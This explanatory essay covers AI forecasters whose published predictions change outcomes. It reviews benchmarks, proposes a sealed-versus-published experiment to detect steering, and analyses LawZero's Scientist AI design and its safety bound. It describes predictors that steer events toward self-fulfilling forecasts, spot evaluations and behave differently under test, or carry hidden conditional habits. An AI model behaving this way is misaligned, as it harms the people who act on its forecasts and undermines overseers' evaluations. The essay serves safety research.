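In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best language model on its ForecastBench competition. Superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, did better, scoring 0.081. By July 2026, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions taken from prediction markets.

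One weakness of the comparison is that the superforecasters last took part in 2024. Hatch, in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, objects that today's models answer completely different questions from the ones the superforecasters answered. Hatch's company sells human forecasts, but the institute also warns that its extrapolation grows less reliable with time. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, adds that entrants receive the market price with each market question. After correction for multiple comparisons, none of the 527 forecasters tested by August, human or machine, had beaten that price.

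Metaculus, a forecasting website, compares professional forecasters and bots season by season, which avoids the time gap. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals led the ten best bots by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 and by 0.26 in summer 2026. The latest gap is too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935), though four of the ten professionals still outranked every individual bot. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reports that bots held first, fourth and fifth place in the site's open summer tournament on 20 August. The best AI and human forecasters are now about equally good at ordinary questions.

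To model its own influence, a predictor needs the less common skill of answering conditional questions, such as how likely a run would be if the newspaper published 60%. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that models did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier, and that experts thought models still trailed superforecasters on these questions. The predictor also has to separate the effect of publication from other causes, because it would overestimate its influence if it blamed publication for runs that weak banks would have suffered anyway.

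### The nearest experiments

No researcher appears to have yet told a language model that people will read and act on its forecast and then checked whether the forecast changes. The closest study concerns feedback from investors' beliefs rather than from the model's own forecast. In *Reflexivity as Prompt*, Park (2026) asked three models whether an anonymised American share index would rise or fall in the next month, using data from the dot-com bubble and the 2008 financial crisis. Some prompts gave only prices, others added company earnings, and the fullest also explained the investor George Soros's theory of reflexivity, in which investors' beliefs move prices and prices then change the businesses themselves.

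When the models saw 60 months of history, the fullest prompt raised GPT-5's accuracy from 52.8% to 59.0% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 54.9% to 59.0%, but lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 56.2% to 52.8%. When they saw 36 months, GPT-5 did worse with the theory than without it. Each figure covers 144 months and has a standard error of about four percentage points, so chance could explain much of this. The prompts never suggested that the model's own forecast would move the market. Park leaves that case, "the forecaster as participant", to future work.

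*When Machines Meet Each Other* (2025) comes closer to a self-affecting forecast. Language-model agents played a game in which a product is worth more to each user when more people use it, so their expectations about participation helped determine participation. Economic theory predicts that everyone will arrive at a forecast that comes true, but the agents expected too few participants at low prices and too many at high ones. Seeing the results of earlier rounds changed their expectations but did not bring them to the self-fulfilling level. This is some evidence against assuming that language models, at least those from 2025, will solve for a fixed point unprompted, although each agent controlled only part of the outcome.

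A predictor may also need to predict its own output to find a consistent forecast. The main evidence that models can do this better than outsiders comes from *Looking Inward*, which found that models trained to predict their own behavior did so more accurately than other models trained on the same data. If both had only learned the pattern in that data, they should have been equally accurate.

The ability did not extend to tasks that required reasoning about long outputs, such as predicting features of a story, or to coordinating with copies of the same model. That coordination task resembles a forecaster's position when other newspapers run the same system.

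*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) found little sign that models can predict their own answers without special training. Models had to find a small change to some data that would flip their own answer. In one variant, the researchers told each model to imagine receiving the altered data in a new conversation and warned it that a separate copy of itself would judge the result. The models followed these steps but usually reasoned about what any predictor would say, and their success rate hardly changed. A forecaster with the same weakness would reason about its own next forecast as it would about any other forecaster's.

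### Drift without any training

A forecaster with frozen parameters can still come to use its influence if it reads its own past forecasts. Fybish and Susnjak describe feedback loops in which a model's predictions become inputs to its later ones. Any forecaster with web access may enter such a loop, for example when it searches for news about a bank and finds its own last forecast in a newspaper.

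The result of the loop depends on how the forecaster uses the record. Suppose the newspaper publishes forecasts for many banks like the original one, and the model looks up how often runs followed. If it reports the last observed frequency, its forecast settles at the honest 0.6. Suppose instead that the record lists its old forecasts with their Brier losses, and the model, asked to be as accurate as possible, moves its forecasts towards those that scored best. Higher forecasts have lower losses for these banks, so over many rounds the forecast rises to 1, and the share of banks that suffer a run rises from 45% to 80%.

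The users in the second case asked only for accuracy, and the extra bank runs are a side effect of how the model pursued it. A real record would be noisy, and the agents in *When Machines Meet Each Other* did not settle even on the self-fulfilling forecast when they could see past results. But in the second loop the model only has to copy what worked before, which it can do without solving for an equilibrium.

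### Sealed and published forecasts

Experimenters could test for steering directly by randomising who sees a forecast.

1. They collect many similar questions whose outcomes readers can affect.
2. A random draw assigns each question to a sealed arm or a published arm.
3. They tell the predictor truthfully whether people will read this forecast, and it answers.
4. They lock the sealed forecasts away and give the published ones to readers, then record what happens in both arms.

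The counterfactual oracle answers before the random draw that decides whether anyone will read its answer, so the answer cannot depend on the result. In this test the draw comes first, because the test measures whether the model behaves differently when its answer will be read.

For the original bank, the main measurement is the average published forecast minus the frequency of runs after publication. This gap is −15 points for a blind predictor, 0 for one that reports the fixed point, and +20 for one that steers for accuracy. In the sealed arm, all three correctly forecast 30%.

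The Brier loss alone would be misleading because the steering predictor has the lowest loss. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner show why by splitting the change in loss into a part due to learning and a part due to steering. If the risk stayed at 0.6, switching the newspaper's forecast from 0.6 to 1 would raise the loss from 0.24 to 0.40. The readers' reaction then reduces the loss to 0.20.

This test should not frighten real depositors, so paid volunteers could play them in a laboratory, each deciding whether to withdraw a small sum after reading the forecast. Experimenters could also adapt a method that Alexander describes for testing causal forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute uses Freeciv, a computer strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and play on many times. Experimenters could reload the same moment, show the players a forecast of 20%, 60% or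 100%, and measure the influence function directly.

### How many questions it takes

A yes-or-no outcome has a variance of at most 0.25. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of size d, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the experimenters need about

n = 7.85 × 0.25 / d²

published questions. That is about 90 for the blind predictor's gap of 15 points and 50 for the steering predictor's 20.

Subtracting the gap in the sealed arm allows for a general bias but doubles the variance, so the test needs about 175 questions in each arm to detect a difference of 15 points. Detecting a predictor that steers only occasionally, with an average gap of 5 points, takes nearly 1,600 in each arm. These figures assume independent outcomes. If every ten questions share the same group of readers, and outcomes within a group have a correlation of 0.1, the required numbers grow by a factor of 1.9.

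The experimenters can answer part of the question much faster by comparing the forecasts alone. The blind predictor's forecast is the same in the sealed and published arms, while the fixed-point predictor's is 30 points higher in the published arm and the steering predictor's is 70 points higher. If forecasts for similar banks vary by about 10 points, five questions in each arm would be enough to detect a rise of 30. The experimenters need the outcomes mainly to find out whether the higher forecasts were honest.

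### Mistakes that look like steering

An honest predictor can produce a gap of +20 by overestimating how strongly readers respond to its forecast. Suppose each point of published forecast adds 0.5 points to the risk, but the predictor estimates 0.7. It solves for the fixed point of p = 0.3 + 0.7p, gets 1, and forecasts that a run is certain, as the steering predictor does.

A second group of banks distinguishes the two. If their risk without a forecast is 0.2 instead of 0.3 and readers react in the same way, the forecast with the lowest expected loss is 0, because a calm bank is now easier to predict.

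| Predictor | Forecast and gap, unread risk 30% | Forecast and gap, unread risk 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Blind to its influence | 30%, −15 points | 20%, −10 points |
| Reports the fixed point | 60%, 0 points | 40%, 0 points |
| Steers for accuracy | 100%, +20 points | 0%, −20 points |
| Honest, but overestimates its influence | 100%, +20 points | 67%, +13 points |

The experimenters could also ask the predictor for secret estimates of how likely a bank run would be after various published forecasts, and check those estimates by publishing randomly chosen numbers at other banks. If the estimates are accurate and the predictor still publishes 100%, that is stronger evidence of steering than if the estimates are wrong.

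Overconfidence is a harder problem because it looks like steering at both kinds of bank. Suppose a predictor finds the fixed point correctly but reports a number twice as far from 50%. It publishes 70% at the first kind of bank, where the risk becomes 65%, and 30% at the second, where the risk becomes 35%. The gaps are +5 and −5 percentage points, with the same signs as a steering predictor's. The training step that Ye and colleagues criticise can produce this kind of bias, at least in the two-outcome case.

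Subtracting the sealed gap doesn't help if the sealed forecasts are all for banks with a 30% risk. The same overconfident predictor would report 10% for those, a gap of −20 points, so subtracting it would turn the published gap of +5 into +25. The sealed arm therefore also needs banks whose risk is 60% or 40% when nobody reads a forecast. An overconfident predictor will give forecasts that are too extreme for those banks too, while one that steers for accuracy will report their risk correctly.

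A gap of zero does not rule out steering. At the three-depositor bank, 15% and 85% are both honest forecasts, so a predictor could choose which banks fail without producing any gap. The experimenters could ask half of the questions as "will there be a run?" and half as "will the bank get through the week without one?". A predictor that tended to give low numbers would answer 15% to both. One that consistently forecast failure would answer 85% to the first and 15% to the second, though this might reflect training data that contained mostly failures rather than a preference for them.

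The hardest problem is that the predictor may recognise the test, as current models often can. If it suspects that experimenters are comparing its forecasts with the outcomes, it can publish 60% until they stop. If it does not believe that anyone will read the published forecasts, it will answer 30% and look blind to its influence. Finding a clear pattern of steering would therefore be stronger evidence than finding none. It helps to tell the predictor only true things, since it then has no deception to detect. Experimenters could also borrow the method that Højmark and colleagues used for beliefs about graders, and train one copy on documents in which the newspaper prints its forecasts and another on documents in which it locks them away. The prompt would then not need to mention readers.

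A newspaper that already publishes forecasts could run the test as part of its normal service by sealing a random tenth of them. To detect a difference of 15 points, it would need about 970 forecasts, 97 of them sealed. At three forecasts a day, that would take less than a year, and the predictor would have the same readers during the test as at any other time.

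## Predictors trained on a fixed dataset with no signal from consequences, 2025 to 2026

A test can detect steering only after a predictor has been built. LawZero, a nonprofit launched in Montreal in June 2025 by the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, wants to train a predictor that is unlikely to steer in the first place. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates the problem with a footballer who plays for Brazil and must also forecast the World Cup. The player could predict that Brazil will lose, then play badly to make the forecast come true.

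LawZero's design, Scientist AI, centers on a predictor that estimates the probability that a statement is true. The predictor may model its own influence, but its training is meant to keep it from steering outcomes. Bengio and colleagues call such a predictor disinterested. In their introduction on LawZero's website, the predictor "has no stake" in the outcomes of its predictions. In the full paper, dated 14 July 2026, it "is given no stake". The difference matters because a network might acquire a stake that its developers did not give it, and the safety argument has to show that this is unlikely.

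### A fixed dataset and a Bayesian target

The developers fix the dataset before training starts. The target of training is the Bayesian posterior. It begins with a prior, which gives some probability to every possible account of how the world works, and then reweights each account by how well it explains the data. If P₀ is the prior and D the dataset, the ideal answer to a question about y in context x is

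P(y | x) = P₀(y | x, D).

Suppose there are only two possible accounts of how depositors behave, both equally likely at the start. In both, a bank has a 30% risk of a run if nobody publishes a forecast. Each percentage point of published forecast adds 0.5 points to that risk in the first account and 0.1 in the second. The data describe ten such banks that a ratings agency publicly put at a 60% risk, and six of them suffered a run. These banks' risk would be 60% under the first account and 36% under the second, so the record is about 3.3 times as likely under the first. The first account's probability therefore rises from 50% to 77%, and the best estimate of the forecast's influence becomes 0.41 points per published point.

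If the first account is true, even a predictor that matched this target perfectly would underestimate its influence. Bengio and colleagues would still call it honest, because the prior and the data determine its answers and preferences about consequences play no part. They don't claim that an honest predictor is always right.

Ordinary text is a poor source for this target because people often write to persuade. The design therefore uses a step called contextualization, which labels each record as either an established fact or a communication act. A Flat Earth Society claim about gravity goes into the dataset as the fact that the society made the claim in 2025. The truth of the claim becomes an unobserved variable that the predictor has to estimate from the rest of the data. This makes the predictor less likely to imitate the AI forecasters described in its data, because stories about them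 are only evidence about their writers.

The predictor also starts from random parameters instead of an existing language model, so it cannot inherit a tendency to produce answers that graders like. A companion network, the Explainer, generates intermediate statements that might explain an answer, such as "depositors distrust this bank's auditor". The predictor assigns probabilities to these statements, and the system can average over several sets of them. People can read the statements and check whether they support the answer.

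### Forecasts as interventions

When an analyst publishes a 60% risk of a bank run, the forecast frightens depositors, but it is also evidence that the bank was already weak. To separate the effect from the evidence, Bengio and colleagues treat each published forecast as an intervention, written do(publish q), in which something outside the model sets the forecast to q. An intervention can change the probabilities the predictor assigns to what happens next, but not those it assigns to earlier facts such as the bank's accounts.

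According to *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, training uses questions about do(publish q), which ask how likely an event would be if the predictor were to output q, whatever it might really output. For the original bank, the correct answer is 0.3 + 0.5q. The predictor thus learns everything a steering predictor would need to know about its readers, but it never has to choose q.

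Two rules are meant to keep training from rewarding such a choice. The first is a stop-gradient on published forecasts, which means that no learning signal may pass back through them. Suppose the training program simulates a newspaper that publishes the predictor's answer of 0.5. Simulated depositors react, and the predictor then estimates the resulting risk. An error in that estimate may change how the predictor models depositors, but not the 0.5 they reacted to.

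The second rule covers the whole training program. The objective, the updates and the choice of which saved version to keep must not depend on what deploying the predictor's answers would cause. Training with these properties is consequence-invariant in the informal sense. The rule forbids choosing among finished predictors by their scores on live banks, because that would favour the steering predictor. Developers may add observations from after deployment to a later predictor's dataset, as ordinary records.

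It is harder to make sure that the predictor answers questions about interventions correctly, because a dataset fixed in advance can't show the effects of a predictor that doesn't exist yet. Bengio and colleagues suggest setting up small artificial situations in which a forecast affects the outcome it predicts, and adding the results to the data. They also require every future event to share a causal mechanism with some past event, so that lessons from old warnings apply to new cases. Fornasiere and colleagues say that evaluating these hypothetical questions accurately is an open problem.

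*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a forum essay about an earlier version of the proposal, argues that a system that never acts cannot learn what causes what, because the same correlation fits several causal explanations. This seems too strong in general, since the dataset can include controlled experiments that other people ran. The argument is more convincing when applied to the predictor's effect on its own readers, because nobody will have run that experiment before the predictor is in use.

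### Code that chooses what to publish

Something still has to pick the number that the newspaper prints. In Scientist AI, a separate program called the scaffold does this. It looks for a forecast that the predictor would still endorse after taking its publication into account:

q = Q(y | x, do(publish q)).

Here Q is the predictor's answer. This is the fixed-point condition from 1954, with the predictor's estimate in place of the true influence function. For the original bank, the scaffold finds 0.6. If several forecasts meet the condition, the scaffold chooses one using an explicit rule that people have audited. If none does, it can publish the one that comes closest.

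Small details of such a rule can have large effects. At the bank with the regulator, the regulator prevents a run if the published risk is at least 0.5, and otherwise a run is certain. The forecast closest to being consistent is 0.5, which is off by 0.5, and the bank survives. If the forecast is 0.499, it is off by 0.501 and the bank fails.

The scaffold also uses the predictor as a guardrail. Before publishing an answer, it uses the predictor to estimate the probability of a designated harm if it publishes the answer and if it publishes nothing. It withholds the answer if publishing would raise the log-odds of harm by a set threshold or more. Suppose the harm is a bank run and the threshold is 0.5. At the three-depositor bank, the risk of a run was 0.38 when depositors who read no forecast each withdrew with probability 0.4. Publishing 0.854 would raise the log-odds of a run by about 2.2,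 so the guardrail blocks that forecast. Publishing 0.146 would lower the log-odds. At the original bank, publishing the only consistent forecast, 0.6, would raise the log-odds by about 1.25, so the newspaper prints nothing and the risk stays at 0.3.

If an honest forecast would double the risk of a bank run, withholding it avoids that harm but leaves depositors without the forecast. Withholding may also stop working once depositors learn the rule, because they could then take silence as a warning. Bengio and colleagues limit their analysis to settings where withholding an answer is the safe default.

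In the paper, the scaffold chooses the consistent forecast with the lowest predicted harm. Fornasiere and colleagues instead mention choosing without regard to consequences, for example by picking the forecast that commits least about the future. At the three-depositor bank, that forecast is presumably 0.5, which leaves a 50% risk of a run, compared with 15% under the safety rule. The safety rule also steers the outcome, but people wrote it and can inspect it. They can't inspect the predictor's answers in the same way, and the scaffold depends on those answers. If the predictor falsely reported that publishing 0.146 would produce a risk of 0.25, the scaffold would reject 0.146 as inconsistent, and even a perfect rule would never select it.

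### Shuffling the future

A predictor might still acquire preferences about consequences even if its training code leaves them out. Bengio and colleagues therefore define consequence-invariance mathematically, based on rearranging possible futures.

Imagine a list of all possible worlds, each with a past, a future and a prior probability. A shuffle, written σ, is a reversible rearrangement of these worlds that leaves the past of each unchanged and preserves the prior probability of every event. If somebody will toss a fair coin tomorrow, exchanging heads and tails throughout is a shuffle. Exchanging a run and no run at the original bank is not, because they aren't equally likely. The definition has three parts:

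- A predictor is consequence-invariant if shuffling a question never changes its answer, so that Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx).
- An objective J is consequence-invariant if a predictor and its shuffled version always get the same loss, so that J(Q) = J(σQ).
- A training process is consequence-invariant if it is as likely to move from σQ to σQ′ as from Q to Q′.

The Bayesian posterior, P₀(x, y, D) divided by P₀(x, D), has this property. A shuffle doesn't change the dataset, because the dataset is in the past, and it preserves both probabilities, so their ratio stays the same.

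Suppose an objective compares two equally accurate predictors and gives a better score to the one whose published answers make heads more likely. Swapping heads and tails would reverse the ranking, so the objective is not invariant. The paper uses a similar argument to show that the definition excludes at least the clearest cases of rewarding consequences. The definition requires invariance only of the objective and the training process, because a half-trained network makes lopsided errors and would almost certainly not be invariant.

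The three-depositor bank happens to have a suitable symmetry. Exchanging a run with no run, and each published forecast p with 1 − p, leaves its influence function unchanged. If the prior also treats the two directions alike, an invariant predictor that is asked about a run but not told the published forecast must answer 0.5, so it can't favour failing banks over calm ones. But a small change can break the symmetry. If the chance of a government guarantee were 12% instead of 10%, the exchange would no longer be a shuffle and would place no limit on the predictor.

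### A random walk that follows its forecast

The paper's main example is a marker that moves one step left or right at a time along a line of whole numbers. Before each step, the system publishes the probability that the marker will move right. The true probability is then set to that forecast, or to the nearest limit if the forecast is below 1/4 or above 3/4. Every forecast from 1/4 to 3/4 is therefore a fixed point, meaning that publishing it makes it correct, so a predictor could influence where the marker goes without ever publishing a false number.

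The relevant shuffle is a mirror that exchanges left and right in both the random noise and the forecasts. An invariant predictor must satisfy

Q(right | position z) = 1 − Q(right | position −z),

so its forecasts at mirrored positions must add up to 1, and its forecast at zero must be 0.5. The table tests three steering policies against this condition.

| Position | Pull towards +10 | Pull towards 0 | Pull towards the nearer of +10 and −10 |
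|---|---|---|---|
| −15 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| −5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 15 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The first policy fails, since its forecasts at −5 and 5 add up to 1.5. Invariance therefore rules out steering the marker to +10 from everywhere. The other two policies pass. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that invariance doesn't rule out steering toward a target that the mirror leaves in place, such as zero. The last column shows that it doesn't rule out steering toward a pair of mirrored targets either, so it would not stop a predictor from driving the marker to an extreme if either extreme would do.

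This policy keeps the marker close to zero. After 10,000 steps its average distance from zero is only 1, compared with typically about 100 when the forecast is always 0.5. The policy also lowers the average Brier loss from 0.25 to about 0.21, because a step with a probability of 0.75 is easier to predict than a coin toss. A predictor that steers for accuracy can therefore pass the mirror test, since the test detects only a preference for one direction over the other, and a preference for predictable outcomes treats left and right alike. Other shuffles might rule out the policy, but the paper does not show that they do.

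A second version of the example adds protection through randomness introduced after deployment. The marker now moves around a ring, and a random offset makes every starting position equally likely. Shuffles can change the offset, so an invariant predictor can't tell the positions apart or drive the marker to any particular one. But few real situations have this kind of symmetry, and according to the paper, the protection depends on how many symmetries the question language can express.

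The outcome also depends on the prior over the system's own forecasts. The mirror argument assumes that all forecasts are equally likely in advance. A footnote considers a prior that is certain of one set of self-fulfilling forecasts. The honest posterior then predicts those forecasts and still counts as invariant. Bunthut's 2019 predictor was in much the same position, because it had a fixed belief about what the box on the desk would say. Treating the forecast as an intervention removes this problem for the question being asked, because the scaffold sets the number itself. But the intervention covers only one published answer. If a bank's survival until Friday also depends on Wednesday's and Thursday's forecasts, the predictor still has to rely on its beliefs about those.

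### The safety bound

Bengio and colleagues accept that a trained network will only approximate the posterior, so they ask how likely training is to produce a dangerous approximation. The designers first name a harmful event H, such as a wave of bank runs. A predictor is dangerous if, under the ideal posterior, deploying it behind the guardrail raises the log-odds of H by more than a chosen limit, compared with never publishing anything.

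The argument sorts predictors into loss bands, which are groups with nearly the same training loss. At any step of training,

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

| Part of the argument | Meaning | Status |
|---|---|---|
| R_shell | The largest share of dangerous predictors in any loss band, among randomly initialised networks | The authors argue that it is small, but cannot compute it |
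| C_bad | The most that training can multiply that share in any band | The theorem assumes that a finite value exists, and the authors argue that it is small |
| The product | The limit on the chance that training yields a dangerous predictor | Proved, given C_bad |
| Safety of the target | The ideal posterior, behind its guardrail, stays within the harm limit | A separate assumption |

The proof is that the share of dangerous predictors after training is at most C_bad × R_shell in every band, so the average over bands can't be higher. If at most one random network in a billion is dangerous at any loss level, and training multiplies that share by at most 1,000, the chance of a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. If training could multiply the share by a billion, the limit would be 1, which every probability satisfies.

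The factor R_shell refers to networks that are hard to sample. Randomly initialised networks almost never forecast well, so the low-loss bands contain only the rare ones that do so by chance. The theorem concerns the share of those networks that would be dangerous.

Another difficulty is that the theorem's assumption about C_bad, that training doesn't greatly favour dangerous predictors, is already close to its conclusion that training seldom produces them. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, an essay about a Bayesian harm bound by Bengio and collaborators, raises a similar problem when it asks whether anyone can enforce the condition behind such a guarantee without assuming what the guarantee was supposed to establish. Consequence-invariance gives a reason to believe the assumption, because it removes any direct reward for being dangerous, but it does not prove it. Training could still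 favour dangerous networks by accident if whatever makes them dangerous also makes them learn faster.

The paper also has a simpler fallback argument that needs no assumption about C_bad. If the posterior is safe behind its guardrail, and training runs long enough for the predictor to approach the posterior, the predictor becomes safe. The bound is meant to cover earlier training steps, when the network is capable but still imperfect.

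### Many errors or one habit

Hubinger and colleagues warned in 2019 that a network might develop an inner goal that training never rewarded. Bengio and colleagues reply that serious harm requires a coordinated pattern of errors about safety, whether the cause is an inner goal or an ordinary mistake. They argue that such patterns are rare at every loss level and that no training signal pushes a predictor towards them. In a 2025 talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio had already argued that agentic predictors take up an exponentially small part of the space of possible predictors.

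They illustrate the rarity with a mental-health chatbot whose replies the predictor screens. Severely harming 100 users might require 100 false safety judgements about each user, or 10,000 in all. If one network in 100 made any given error, and the errors were independent, only one network in 10^20,000 would make all 10,000. They offer this figure only to give a sense of scale, and the theorem doesn't assume independence.

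If the errors are not independent, dangerous networks can be much more common. For example, if one network in a million had a single internal feature that produced all 10,000 errors, at least one in a million would be dangerous.

Errors can easily share a cause, as the original bank example shows. Suppose a predictor estimates that each point of published risk raises the actual risk of a run by 0.1 points, when the true effect is 0.5 points. The scaffold solves q = 0.3 + 0.1q and gets 0.33. The predictor estimates that publishing this would raise the log-odds of a run by 0.15, which is under the threshold of 0.5, so the newspaper prints it. The true rise is 0.71, so a correct estimate would have blocked the forecast. The same wrong number leads to the same misjudgement at every bank of this kind, whether there are ten or 10,000, without any scheming. Scientist AI depends on shared causes,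 because what it learns from the past applies to the future only if the same mechanisms operate in both.

An appendix to the paper represents a predictor's errors as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each question. In the simplest case, the arrow is equally likely to point in any direction. Suppose there are a million questions, of which 10,000 matter for H. On average, 1% of the total squared error falls on those 10,000, and the chance that 2% or more does is at most about one in 10^850. Real networks don't make errors in random directions, because they use the same parameters to answer many questions. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that if harmful errors lie along directions that many networks share, the estimate of rarity weakens and can fail.

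The fine-tuning that Wang and colleagues examined often amounted to one nearly constant change inside the model, which is some evidence that a model can acquire a habit through a simple change. If *some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* is right that generality favours reasoning about consequences, most good predictors would already have that ability, and a small change might be enough to make them apply it to the effects of their own answers and start steering outcomes.

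The best defense of the proposal is that training can easily correct a simple habit. A predictor that always underestimated its influence would make errors in all the artificial test situations, so its loss would rise. This is an advantage over training on resolved questions alone, where a predictor's false belief about its own influence may not increase its loss. The proposal also requires safety questions to make up a meaningful share of training.

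A habit that operates only under certain conditions is harder to correct. Suppose safety questions are 1% of training, and the habit affects one in 10,000 of them, with a squared error of 0.25 each time. It then adds only 0.00000025 to the average loss, so training could easily fail to remove it. Such a habit should be rarer among random networks than an unconditional one, because it requires an extra rule for when to act, but nobody knows how much rarer. Its rarity depends on how complicated it is, not on how many errors it causes. The bound might therefore be extremely small or too large to be useful, and we can't determine which from the mathematics alone.

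Bengio and colleagues also argue that an inner goal would either leave visible traces in the Explainer's statements or cause errors that raise the loss. They concede that a network could hold beliefs it never expresses in words, and that their design only partly solves the problem of finding out what a model really believes.

They propose testing the argument by training many predictors, grouping them by loss and searching each group for dangerous ones. Researchers could also check whether anything the training program responds to, such as the gradients, predicts which members of a group are dangerous. Finding many dangerous predictors in one group would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but finding none would not confirm it.

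### Cost, feasibility and results

In April 2026, Bengio discussed the project with Wiblin, a podcast host at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. LawZero had raised about $35 million, whereas a model as large as the leading companies' systems would cost billions. Bengio argued that the design could reuse most existing techniques and data, and that it might produce a more capable system because it trains directly on what is true. Wiblin was sceptical because companies would presumably invest in the method if so. Bengio answered that competition keeps them focused on small changes to what they already do, and that the mathematics was not yet public. The mathematics has since appeared in the paper. Critics also worry that Scientist AI will arrive too late to matter, and Bengio thought that even a convincing demonstration would take a year or two of engineering.

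*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* predicts that LawZero will always trail laboratories whose systems can explore, because seeking out information is usually the best way to do science. The 2026 design answers part of this objection by letting the scaffold search databases and run tools for the predictor. Bengio also told Wiblin about work on a full agent, which would use the predictor to estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve the user's goal safely. Such an agent chooses actions for their consequences by design, and the July theorem doesn't cover it.

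The forum essay also objects that a predictor asked how to cure cancer might describe a plan that involves building a dangerous agent. A predictor that only assigns probabilities would not produce such a plan, but it could rate one that a user or another program suggested. Searching many plans for the one with the highest rating would then supply the optimisation that the predictor lacks. The guardrail is supposed to withhold dangerous ratings, which requires a good definition of harm. Bengio and colleagues remark that a definition able to withstand strong optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself.

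Contextualization is also unfinished, because the paper lists what it must achieve but gives no complete algorithm. It would mean converting an enormous body of text into correctly labelled records, and labelling a common falsehood as an established fact would distort the target itself. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the press release for the paper, describes the argument as "not an absolute guarantee". It also excludes deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes and larger agents built around the predictor.

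Fornasiere and colleagues write that LawZero is building the system in stages and testing each component at increasing scale. On 10 November 2026, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* still described the system as under construction. LawZero does not appear to have published results from a working version by early December, so there is no experimental evidence yet on whether this training produces a predictor that models its influence without using it.

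The first results may come from fine-tuning an existing language model, which is cheaper than training a new one. Bengio and colleagues suggest doing this on contextualized data with the Scientist AI objective, which could show whether the method makes a model more accurate or more honest. But the model would begin with all the tendencies it had already learned from human text, whereas the safety argument is about how common dangerous predictors are among networks that start from random parameters.
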